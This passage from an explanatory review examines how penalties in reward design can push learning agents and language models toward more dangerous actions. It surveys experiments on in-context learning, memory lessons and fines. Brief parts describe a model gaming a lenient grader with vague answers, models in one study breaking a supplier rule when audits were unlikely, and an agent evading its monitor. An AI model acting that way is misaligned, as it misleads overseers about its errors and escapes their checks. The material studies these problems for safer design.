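With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is right more than half the time, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is right more than 90% of the time.

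Judging a penalty on wrong answers requires knowing how often the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and abstains. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. After training with a higher penalty, it answers 45% correctly and 15% incorrectly, and abstains on the other 40%. Errors have fallen by 25 percentage points, but correct answers have also fallen by 15 points, a drop of one quarter. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

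A higher penalty may have less effect than the formula implies if training uses GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group. If one of eight rollouts answers and the other seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. This holds whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000, because a larger penalty increases the spread by the same factor. Training on such groups therefore makes answering more likely whenever the model is right more than half the time.

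The next table shows the success rate above which training favours answering when four of the eight rollouts answer and four abstain:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct threshold | Threshold with GRPO's division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 66% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% |
| Very large | close to 100% | 75% |

These figures are calculated from the reward formula, not measured on a trained model, and they assume that the rollouts succeed or fail independently. A designer who saw too many wrong answers and kept raising the penalty would get little further improvement. Without the division, the average update would have the correct threshold at every penalty.

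A penalty for wrong answers can also backfire if the grader misses some errors. Suppose the model can give a precise answer, a vague answer or none. The precise answer is right 70% of the time and the grader catches every error, so its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3w, where w is the penalty. The vague answer is right 50% of the time. The grader marks it wrong 20% of the time and gives it 0 points the other 30%, because its claim is unclear. Its expected score is 0.5 − 0.2w.

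| Penalty | Best choice | Errors the grader records | Actual errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 2 | Precise answer | 30% | 30% |
| between 2 and 2.5 | Vague answer | 20% | 50% |
| above 2.5 | Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 2.2 would increase actual errors but lower the recorded error rate. This could happen even if the model judged the odds correctly. A designer could detect it by having people check a sample of the answers that the grader did not mark wrong.

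## Language models that learn from outcomes in their context

A language model can learn from outcomes while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Its answers also depend on the text in its context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any notes from memory. If that text records that an action failed, the model may choose differently next time. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the record stays in the context.

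People's decisions from experience resemble learning in context more than they resemble training. Training turns each outcome into small changes to the weights, and the model can't look up the outcome afterwards. A model with a record of outcomes in its context can consult individual outcomes each time it chooses, much as a person recalls past rounds. Its sample can be small because the record is short or because the model uses little of it. For example, an agent that stores only its last ten runs has a small sample even if it averages them perfectly, and a model with a hundred rounds in its context may still choose as if it had read only the last one.

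No one appears to have tested a language model on the three-option tax problem, so the accident rates below for that problem are predictions calculated from its payoffs, where the Safe option always returns 1.35.

### A hundred rounds with full feedback

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the tax problem. It compared 110 people with two inexpensive models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose 100 times between two options with unknown payoffs and saw both payoffs after every choice. Each of the four tasks had at least 25 people and 160 simulated agents. Half of the agents saw the history only as earlier messages in a chat, and the other half received a full list of past choices and payoffs with every new question.

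Two of the tasks offered a choice between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble with a rare, large outcome. The table shows how often each group took the gamble.

| Gamble | People | Gemini, list | Gemini, chat | GPT, list | GPT, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% |
| −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | 28% | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% |

The first gamble loses 0.1 points on average and the second gains 0.1. People and models mostly made the worse choice in both tasks, as if the rare outcome hardly mattered. In the first task, all four groups of agents made the worse choice more often than people did.

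But the models arrived at these choices differently from people. Horowitz and Plonsky counted how often each chose the option that had paid more in the previous round. In the first task, GPT with the full list chose it 98% of the time. An agent that took the gamble equally often but ignored the previous round would have chosen it 82% of the time. For people, both figures were 67%.

People reacted to the last round in ways that cancelled out. When the gamble lost 10, those who had just taken it were more likely to stop gambling than when it gained (33% compared with 22%). Those who had played safe were more likely to start gambling (58% compared with 48%), even though they had just seen the gamble do badly. Psychologists call this "surprise triggers change". The models showed neither this pattern nor the wavy reaction to rare events found in people. They avoided the gamble in the round after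 a loss, but the effect had almost gone one round later.

A model that chose whichever option had the highest payoff in the previous round of the tax problem would behave like a naive sampler that draws a single round. Raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 would then backfire, increasing the model's accident rate from 2.9% to 5.6%, compared with an increase from 1.86% to 2.33% for people.

GPT in the chat format more closely followed another rule: it tended to repeat a choice that had just earned a positive payoff and to switch after any other result. This rule matched 88% of its choices across the four tasks. It also explains GPT's 49% in the second task, where the certain option paid 0 and the gamble usually paid −1, so GPT kept switching.

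In the tax problem, every payoff without an accident is positive at either tax. An agent that followed this rule strictly would keep its first choice until it had an accident, and would never leave Safe once it had chosen it. If its first choice and its switches were random, it would have 1.33 accidents on average before settling on Safe, at either tax. The same model could therefore be very sensitive to the tax in one format and insensitive to it in another.

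### Better choices with partial feedback

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on three psychological tasks and compared the models with 120 people per task.

One was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws from four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Two decks pay a lot, but their penalties outweigh the gains. The other two pay less but are better in the long run. Within each pair, one deck has rarer penalties. The bad deck with rare penalties is the closest parallel to High-Risk.

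All five models drew from the good decks more often than people did, and all but GPT-4o came close to two standard algorithms for bandit problems. In the last ten rounds, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the good deck with rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with frequent, smaller penalties. People chose the two about equally often. These two decks had the same average payoff, so neither preference lowered the expected payoff, but both suggest that the models responded to how often penalties occurred.

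These results may conflict less with those of Horowitz and Plonsky than they seem to, because the players saw only the payoff of the deck they chose. Suppose a model compares the last payoff it saw from each deck. After a large penalty, it avoids that deck and so sees no newer payoff from it, but avoiding the deck is the right choice in this task. Under full feedback, the same model would see the deck pay well in the next round and return to it. Judging each option by its latest known payoff can therefore look nearly optimal in one experiment and reckless in the other.

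Li and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that the language models relied more on accumulated past outcomes than people did. They call this a higher learning rate, but a higher value in their model means slower forgetting, whereas a larger step size in the delta rule means faster forgetting. Slow forgetting seems to contradict the strong recency that Horowitz and Plonsky found. But a model that avoided a deck because of one old penalty would also seem to have a long memory, and the fitted values don't distinguish this avoidance from slow forgetting.

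In the tax problem with partial feedback, a model that used the latest payoff it had seen from each option would behave like the epsilon-greedy learner without random choices, if its first try of each option went well. The heavy tax would then do more harm than the moderate one only in runs of 23 rounds or fewer.

Li and colleagues' other tasks are less informative about rare events. In a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changed from time to time, the best strategy was to switch after an error and otherwise stay, so it was correct to consider only the latest outcome. Another task stated the odds and had players bet a share of their points on which of two colours hid a coin. The models nearly always picked the more likely colour, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points even at odds of 6 to 4. Betting that much raises the expected score but carries a 40% chance of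 losing almost everything.

### Described risks and lists of outcomes

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, directly compared the two ways of learning about a risk. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices, either with stated probabilities or with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. One choice was between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000. Each model answered 324 versions of the questions ten times. The versions differed in the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

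The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, trained to work through problems in steps, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. For the best-known ones (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the correlation with choices that maximize expected value was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5, and their choices often changed with the order of the options. Neither group chose much like people did, and the highest correlation between a well-known model's choices and the human choices was 0.42.

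Every model moved away from the ideal when it received lists of payoffs instead of probabilities. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. It was also large for most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee that a model will use a list of outcomes well. The well-known conversational models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

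The study is a better guide to ordinary risks than to rare accidents because no outcome had a probability below 10%. It also used only three pairs of options. Six of the 20 models were intermediate versions from the same family, Olmo 3, so the study tested fewer than 20 independent models.

### Models, prompts or tasks

The type of model explains part of the disagreement. Horowitz and Plonsky used two conversational models and required a single-letter answer, which left no room to calculate an average. Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models used lists of payoffs poorly. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat people at the Iowa task, and they are not reasoning models either, so the type of feedback is a more likely explanation for their results. No one appears to have tested this by running the same models on both tasks.

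The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. Li and colleagues tried 19 variations of the Iowa task with GPT-4o, changing the context, the scale of the payoffs and the character the model was asked to play, and found the same general pattern. In Ge and colleagues' study, however, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the ideal. Asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well, perhaps because conversational models wrote more without calculating better.

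In the tax problem, the outcome depends on how many rounds the record contains and how many the model uses. The next table assumes full feedback and a model that picks the option with the best average in the rounds it uses.

| Information used | Predicted accident rate, tax 0.4 | Predicted accident rate, tax 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last round only | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 10 rounds | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 20 rounds | 1.6% | 1.7% |
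| 100 rounds | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Stated probabilities | 0 | 0 |

A strong reasoning model with 100 rounds in its context should be safer under the heavy tax than under the moderate one. With only ten rounds, the same model should be safer under the moderate tax, even though it reasons just as well, because more than half of these short records would contain no High-Risk accident. Conversational models are harder to predict. Those that follow the latest outcome belong near the top of the table, while those swayed by the order of the options may hardly respond to the tax.

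A test would therefore need long histories and a varied order of options. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offers a model nine work contracts in sequence, which it can accept or decline. The model earns a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure, and earlier results stay in its context. With an even chance of success, nine contracts usually include several failures, but at High-Risk's 6% accident rate, nine rounds would contain no accident 57% of the time.

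### Lessons written after a chance failure

Many agents store short lessons instead of a full record of past runs. The model writes a lesson after each run and reads stored lessons before later runs. A lesson can give a single outcome far more influence than it would have in an average.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 current models and 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task offered two tools at the same cost. The better one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. The procedure had three steps:

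1. The model received a scripted account of a previous run, in which an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed by chance.
2. The model wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system.
3. A new session of the same model received the success counts from 180 to 365 runs of each tool, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It then chose a tool.

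The lesson added no evidence, because the new session already included the counts and the previous result. But after the better tool failed by chance, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models given an irrelevant note instead. So the failure alone had almost no effect on models that had the counts, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky found strong reactions to one bad round. This difference may be partly because the models were newer and partly because they were given the totals.

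Results varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, with or without the lesson. With the lesson, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 28% of the time and Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time. Each model read lessons it had written itself, so the experiment can't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or followed them too readily.

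Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a failure can be a sign that a tool has just broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, and the lesson's effect in those tasks was about 4 percentage points instead of 18. In Nakayashiki's printed examples of lessons that changed a choice, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, and the model then applied it to the first step of the next run.

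Lucky successes did much less harm than chance failures. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models with the resulting lesson chose it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant note. One possible reason for the difference is that, after a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a mistake. When Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a single instruction that covered both successes and failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The remedies might also stop a model from learning that a tool has broken, which the experiment did not test because none of its failures came from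 a real fault.

The study has a preregistered analysis and 90,084 valid answers, but it tested only one lesson at a time. Language models also did most of the work on the study, including the reviews, and no one has replicated it yet.

For the tax problem, it suggests that lessons could do more harm under the moderate tax than under the heavy one. Suppose an agent first chooses the option with the highest frequent payoff and writes a lesson when it has an accident. Under the heavy tax, the accident happens on High-Risk, so a lesson to switch leads to something safer. Under the moderate tax, the accident usually happens on Low-Risk, and High-Risk has the next-highest frequent payoff. If the lesson is only to use another option, the agent could move to High-Risk and double its risk. This prediction goes well beyond the experiment, which had only two tools and gave the models a long record of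 both.

### Learned or imitated choices

A language model could also make human-like choices by repeating what its training text says about how people choose, instead of learning from the outcomes in its context.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B readily copy reported choices. In one experiment, the prompt described two currencies of equal value and gave examples of people's choices, such as 28 units of one over 26 of the other. These choices show only that people prefer more money, but the models still came to favour the currency people had chosen, though less strongly when doing so would halve their expected payoff.

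In another experiment, the prompt reported how people had responded to bets on a coin toss. Models that read about cautious people rejected more bets than models that read about bold ones. It made no significant difference whether the report covered 10,583 people or 43.

The models even copied behaviour that was described as a bias in the prompt. GPT-4o normally gave losses about 9% more weight than gains, but it gave them 79% more when the prompt included the summary of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people. This is weaker evidence of imitation, because the prompt also included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, and the model may have been following it. All these experiments put the human choices in the prompt, so they don't show how much a model copies from its training data when the prompt doesn't include anyone else's choices.

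Horowitz and Plonsky's results are evidence against simple imitation of people in repeated choices. A model that imitated people should also have reproduced their wavy reaction to rare events and their switching after surprises. The models shared only people's overall preference, which the models' reaction to the latest outcome is enough to explain. They could still have learned the general finding that people neglect rare events, but not the details.

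Later training also seems to make models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's choices. Base models, trained only to continue text, predicted these choices better than the assistants and reasoning models built from them. The average difference was small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This would make sense if imitating text made models human-like and later training for correct answers partly reversed that. Newer models may still handle rare accidents badly, since a model can differ from people by neglecting such accidents even more than they do.

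Language models may learn to choose by expected value partly through imitation. Ge and colleagues compared successive training stages of the Olmo 3 models and found that the later stages, which included reinforcement learning, produced no systematic change. They suggest that the difference between reasoning and conversational models arose earlier, when the models learned from example answers.

In the tax problem, a model that learns from outcomes should choose High-Risk more often under the heavy tax if ordinary payoffs replace High-Risk's accidents in the record. A model that imitates people should change its choices when the prompt reports what other people chose, even if the payoffs stay the same. A test would also need new payoffs and a new story, because the original experiments have been public since 2020 and may be in the training data.

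### Fines that a prompt describes

Two studies have tested how language models respond to penalties, though neither included a more dangerous action that was exempt from the penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Some prompts also described a fine and the likelihood of an audit.

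Ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier when the prompt gave a direct command and didn't mention a fine. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B. The other five still complied every time.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The fine had turned a rule against lateness into a price for it. But the prompt also showed that enforcement was weak, so the fine alone may not have caused the drop. A $2,400 fine would only have equalled the saving even if it were certain, and because it was unlikely, the violation was profitable on average.

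Here, a small penalty was worse than none because it weakened a rule the models had been following. The tax problem has no such rule, so the penalty there backfires for a different reason. The two effects could combine if a prompt forbade both risky options but stated a charge only for Low-Risk. A model might then take the missing charge as permission to choose High-Risk. The purchasing experiment couldn't test this conjecture because the fine applied equally to every uncertified supplier.

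In the second study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents experienced penalties instead of only reading about them. Four players repeatedly decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, and in some games they could punish one another. Among human players, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among language-model agents, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. An agent in this game has to work out what the other players are punishing, whereas a tax on Low-Risk is subtracted directly from its payoff. Models that fail to respond to punishment from other players may therefore still respond to a tax.

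## Setting a penalty that does not favour a more dangerous action

Yakobi and colleagues conclude that a tax backfires when it makes a more dangerous action give the best outcome more often. For example, a tax above 0.5 on Low-Risk does this for High-Risk. A designer can therefore check for the problem in advance by comparing each action's payoff, after the penalty, when nothing goes wrong. The rules that follow are based on payoff calculations and experiments with people, not on tests of trained AI policies.

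### Keeping the frequent payoffs in order of safety

The simplest correction is to penalise both risky options. With a penalty of 0.7 on each, Low-Risk usually yields 1.30 and High-Risk 0.80, while Safe still yields 1.35. Safe yields the most in every round, so it has the highest average in a sample of any size. An agent that sees only its own rewards can learn this without having an accident, and a Safe rollout gets the highest reward in any GRPO group that also contains risky ones. A penalty of 0.8 on Low-Risk alone leaves High-Risk with the highest usual reward, 1.5.

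The two taxes don't have to be equal for Safe to rank first. The tax only has to be above 0.65 on Low-Risk and above 0.15 on High-Risk. But taxes of 0.8 and 0.2 would leave Low-Risk at 1.2 and High-Risk at 1.3, which would favour High-Risk whenever Safe is unavailable. An equal tax avoids this at every level because it keeps High-Risk half a point below Low-Risk. If an equal tax is too low, small samplers keep choosing Low-Risk, but the tax doesn't push them to High-Risk.

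The rule is harder to apply when the safe payoff varies. If Safe gives 3 points with probability .45 and otherwise nothing, no reasonable tax makes Safe the best option in every round. For an agent that draws five rounds, an equal tax of 0.7 still lowers the accident rate from 2.2% to 1.5%, whereas a tax of 0.8 on Low-Risk alone raises it to about 2.8%.

A wide tax can also suppress useful actions. If the reward for Safe is only 0.6, the equal tax has to exceed 1.4 before Safe looks better than Low-Risk. A tax of 1.45 lowers the expected value of Low-Risk from 1.34 to −0.07, so a well-informed agent whose only alternative is to do nothing and earn 0 would do nothing.

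Designers could instead add 1.45 points to the reward for Safe. The three options would rank as they do under the equal tax, and Low-Risk would keep its full value wherever Safe is unavailable. But in a task with many steps, the agent might repeat the safe action to collect the bonus, like the football player that keeps touching the ball.

### Charging for the risk at every choice

A designer worried about accidents might raise the loss for each one from 20 points to 200, which lowers the expected value of High-Risk from 0.21 to −10.59. But an agent with five draws still has a 73% chance of drawing no accidents, in which case it makes the same choice as before.

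Increasing severity has more effect on a delta-rule learner, because the effect of a larger loss takes longer to fade. With a step size of .16, the larger loss makes the learner avoid High-Risk for 31 accident-free rounds after an accident instead of 18. With a step size of .9, the learner avoids it for only 4 rounds instead of 3.

The alternative is to charge for the risk each time the agent takes it. An accident on Low-Risk costs 22 points, because the agent also misses the usual 2, so the expected loss per choice is 0.03 × 22 = 0.66. For High-Risk it is 0.06 × 21.5 = 1.29. If designers subtract these amounts at every choice, the usual payoffs become

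2 − 0.66 = 1.34 for Low-Risk, and

1.5 − 1.29 = 0.21 for High-Risk.

These are the expected values from the original problem without a tax. A single accident-free round now ranks the three options correctly. If the accident still deducts 20 points, the agent is penalised twice for the risk, which makes it more cautious but does not change the order. The proximity penalty in Hao's robot experiments worked similarly.

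### Frequent or severe punishment

Experiments on people support frequent penalties. *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), an article from ATS, a group that supports the Technion in Israel, describes research led by Kinneret Teodorescu with Ori Plonsky, Shahar Ayal and Rachel Barkan. Participants could repeatedly earn more by reporting a false result. At first no one checked their answers, but later the researchers checked some at random and fined people for false ones. One group faced frequent checks and small fines, and another faced rare checks and large fines.

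Frequent small fines reduced cheating more than rarer, larger fines with the same expected cost. The difference was largest among people who had cheated most when there were no checks, and it persisted when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. The four studies, with 816 participants in total, also found that more frequent checks had no advantage once even the rarer checks were moderately common.

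One would expect that limit from small samples. If the fine follows 5% of violations, someone who recalls five violations has a 77% chance of recalling no fine. At 10%, the chance is 59%, and at 50% it is only 3%, so further checks can add little. ATS reports that where fewer than 10% of violations are punished, raising that rate by a few percentage points can reduce violations drastically.

In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) tested a policy of mildly punishing every early violation. Eighty students played in groups of four for 200 rounds. One button always paid 1 point. The other, which counted as a violation, paid 3 points, or nothing if the player was punished. Under the comparison policy, one randomly chosen violator in each group lost the payoff in each round. Under the early-punishment policy, the first 200 violations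 in each group were all punished.

Students violated the rule in 67% of choices under the first policy and 8% under the second. The second policy also needed fewer punishments, an average of 56 per group compared with more than 190 under the first. But under the first policy, a violation earned at least 1.5 points on average whenever someone else in the group also broke the rule. Many violations were therefore profitable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small samples.

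A simulation in the same paper separates frequency from severity better. The simulated agents saved 2 points by breaking the rule and faced an expected fine of 3, at least until the punishments ran out. When Erev and colleagues lowered the chance of detection, they raised the fine to compensate:

| Chance of detection | Fine | Violations when early ones are punished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.3 | 11% |
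| 70% | 4.3 | 16% |
| 30% | 10 | 29% |
| 10% | 30 | 54% |

The researchers also tried the idea in seven university exams, each held in two rooms. In one room, supervisors drew up the seating plan 50 minutes into the exam instead of at the start, which left them free to give early warnings. In all seven exams, students in that room reported less cheating. The study measured only the students' impressions, though Erev and Marx later cited it as showing that the change reduced cheating.

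*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest evidence that the usual payoff matters more than the average. In its game about behaviour in a pandemic, groups of four chose between a responsible and a reckless action for 60 rounds. The reckless action usually paid 1 point but had a 2% chance of losing 60, so it lost 0.22 points on average. The responsible action paid 0, but in the basic game it carried the same 2% chance of losing 60 if anyone else in the group was reckless.

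| Condition | Average payoff of being reckless | Responsible choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic game | −0.22 | 9% |
| Responsible players fully protected | −0.22 | 9% |
| Charge of 1.2 for every reckless choice | −1.42 | 85% |
| Charge of 1.2 in 95% of cases, gain of 24 in the rest | −0.16 | 60% |

Protecting responsible players made their action the better one on average, yet hardly anyone chose it. The small charge worked because it changed the usual reckless payoff from 1 to −0.2. In the last condition, the occasional gain of 24 made the average loss from recklessness slightly smaller than in the basic game, but the responsible choice was still far more common. Roth and colleagues added that condition after seeing the first results. Participants had only two options, so the results can't establish whether a charge on one reckless action would have pushed them to another.

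They also had no way to avoid the charge. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) followed up with two preregistered experiments in which people could choose whether to accept enforcement. An AI agent that can disable or avoid its monitor raises a similar problem, because the penalty then applies only to the violations the agent leaves visible.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more mixed. *Regulation enforcement*, which analyses mining data from 2004 to 2009, reports that higher penalties didn't improve safety at the existing rate of inspections, but that accidents fell significantly when inspections became more frequent at those higher penalties. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* cites studies in which high penalties made enforcement more effective but low ones did not. Even a penalty that is applied often can therefore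 be too small. In the three-option problem, a tax of 0.4 on both risky options applies in nearly every round in which the agent takes a risk, but it still leaves Low-Risk above Safe.

Severe penalties can also make enforcement less frequent. Mualem's *Unfair Justice* describes experiments in which people choosing whether to punish or warn violators punished less often when the fine was 99 points than when it was 11. People who label an AI agent's violations might show the same reluctance if they knew that each label carried a huge penalty, though this is conjecture.

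A learner trained on outcomes has to encounter a rare disaster before the penalty can deter it, whereas people can be deterred by a description of the odds. In a classic study, 83% of participants given such a description preferred to lose 5 for certain rather than face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Erev and Marx suggest that this result helps explain why rare, severe penalties appeal to designers, who could easily conclude from it that rare disasters deter people.

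### Unknown probabilities and unlisted actions

To set the penalty equal to the expected loss, designers need the accident probabilities, which they may not know. If they estimate them from a few trials, they have the same problem as the agent. Fifty trials of High-Risk have a 4.5% chance of containing no accident. A designer who saw no accidents and therefore set the penalty at zero would recreate the original problem.

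A more cautious method is to base the penalty on the highest accident rate that is plausible given the record. After 50 trials without an accident, the upper 95% confidence limit is 5.8%, which gives High-Risk a penalty of about 1.25 points. After 500 such trials, the limit is 0.6% and the penalty is about 0.13 points. However, harmless new actions also start with a heavy penalty. The agent may then avoid them, so someone else has to run the trials that would lower it.

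An equal tax needs less information because designers don't have to know how dangerous each action is. They need to know which actions are dangerous and the usual reward for each action, which they can learn from a short trial.

Neither method covers a dangerous action that nobody has listed. Suppose the agent discovers an action that usually yields 1.6 points but causes an accident 10% of the time. If the tax of 0.7 applies only to Low-Risk and High-Risk, the new action has the highest usual payoff. Taxing every unapproved action would reduce that payoff to 0.9, but a discovery that usually yielded 2.5 would still yield 1.8 after the tax and look better than Safe. Only capping the reward for unapproved actions below 1.35 would prevent this in every case, and the agent would then have no reason to use good discoveries either.

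A penalty for accidents is worth keeping alongside the taxes because it applies whichever action caused the accident. It won't deter an agent with few samples, but if someone records which action preceded each accident, the records will show over many attempts that an action is missing from the list.

### Removing an action instead of pricing it

Designers can block an action if they can recognize it before it happens. Blocking only Low-Risk would be a mistake, because a ban affects the agent's choices like an unlimited tax. With five draws and Safe at 1.35, the accident rate would rise from 2.6% to 4.4%, exactly as under a heavy tax. Designers should first block High-Risk, the most dangerous action. A tax of 0.7 on Low-Risk is then enough to put Safe ahead.

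A ban is better than a penalty if no situation justifies the action, or if even a few accidents are unacceptable. A penalty affects what the agent prefers, but many agents also take some actions at random. Suppose an agent faces the three-option problem a million times and chooses at random 1% of the time. However large the penalty, it would choose High-Risk at random about 3,300 times and have about 200 accidents as a result, all of which blocking High-Risk would prevent.

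A penalty is better than a ban when an action is sometimes right but the designers can't say in advance when. For example, a self-driving car may occasionally have to cross a solid line to avoid a collision. A penalty discourages crossing but still allows it, while a ban could force the car into something worse. A ban therefore requires that the agent have a tolerable alternative in every situation where the ban applies. The ban also has to remain active after training, since an agent that has relied on a safety filter may behave dangerously without it.

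### Testing a penalty before using it

Designers can check for a backfire by training the same kind of agent at several penalties. In the three-option problem, the most informative taxes lie on either side of 0.5, where the usual payoffs of the risky options cross. The next table sets the accident rates calculated earlier for a tax on Low-Risk beside those for a tax on both risky options, again for naive samplers with Safe at 1.35:

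| Tax | Low-Risk taxed, 5 draws | Low-Risk taxed, 30 draws | Both taxed, 5 draws | Both taxed, 30 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0 | 0 |

A test that compared only 0 and 0.4 would find no problem, and one that used 30 draws could miss the harm that a tax of 0.8 does to an agent with five. For a trained policy, the procedure would be:

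1. Estimate what each action usually pays by taking the median of its rewards. Calculate the penalty at which the penalized action's median would fall below that of a more dangerous action.
2. Choose at least four penalties, including zero and one on each side of that crossing.
3. Train several agents at each penalty from different random starting points. Repeat this with different amounts of data per decision, such as a longer history, a smaller step size or larger groups of rollouts.
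4. Record how often each agent takes every dangerous action, including the unpenalized ones, and how many accidents it has.
5. Repeat the test with the penalty on all the dangerous actions.

If a rise in accidents disappears when the agent uses more data, small samples probably caused it. If the rise remains, the penalty has probably made the more dangerous action worth more on average, and the designers have to change the rewards.

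Rare accidents make such tests large. Suppose the accident rate is 2% at one penalty and 3% at a higher one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of rounds needed at each penalty is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,820.

A 90% chance of detecting the difference between accident rates of 2% and 3% requires about 5,100 rounds at each penalty. With 100 rounds at each, the expected result is two accidents at one penalty and three at the other, too few to tell the rates apart.

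Testers who know the accident probabilities, for example because they built the simulator, can calculate the accident rate from the agent's choices, as Yakobi and colleagues did. Suppose the agent chooses Low-Risk two-thirds of the time at the lower penalty and High-Risk half of the time at the higher one, and otherwise chooses Safe. The accident rates are again 2% and 3%, but about 86 rounds at each penalty would now be enough.

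Both calculations treat the rounds as independent, but rounds played by the same trained agent may not be, because one training run can settle on Safe and another on High-Risk. In the extreme case, each run always chooses the same one of these two options, so an average accident rate of 2% means that a third of the runs chose High-Risk, and 3% means that half did. Detecting that difference takes about 133 training runs at each penalty, however many rounds each agent plays afterwards. That is easy for a three-option simulation but would take far too much compute for a large language model, so designers of such models would have to look for the effect in smaller models first.
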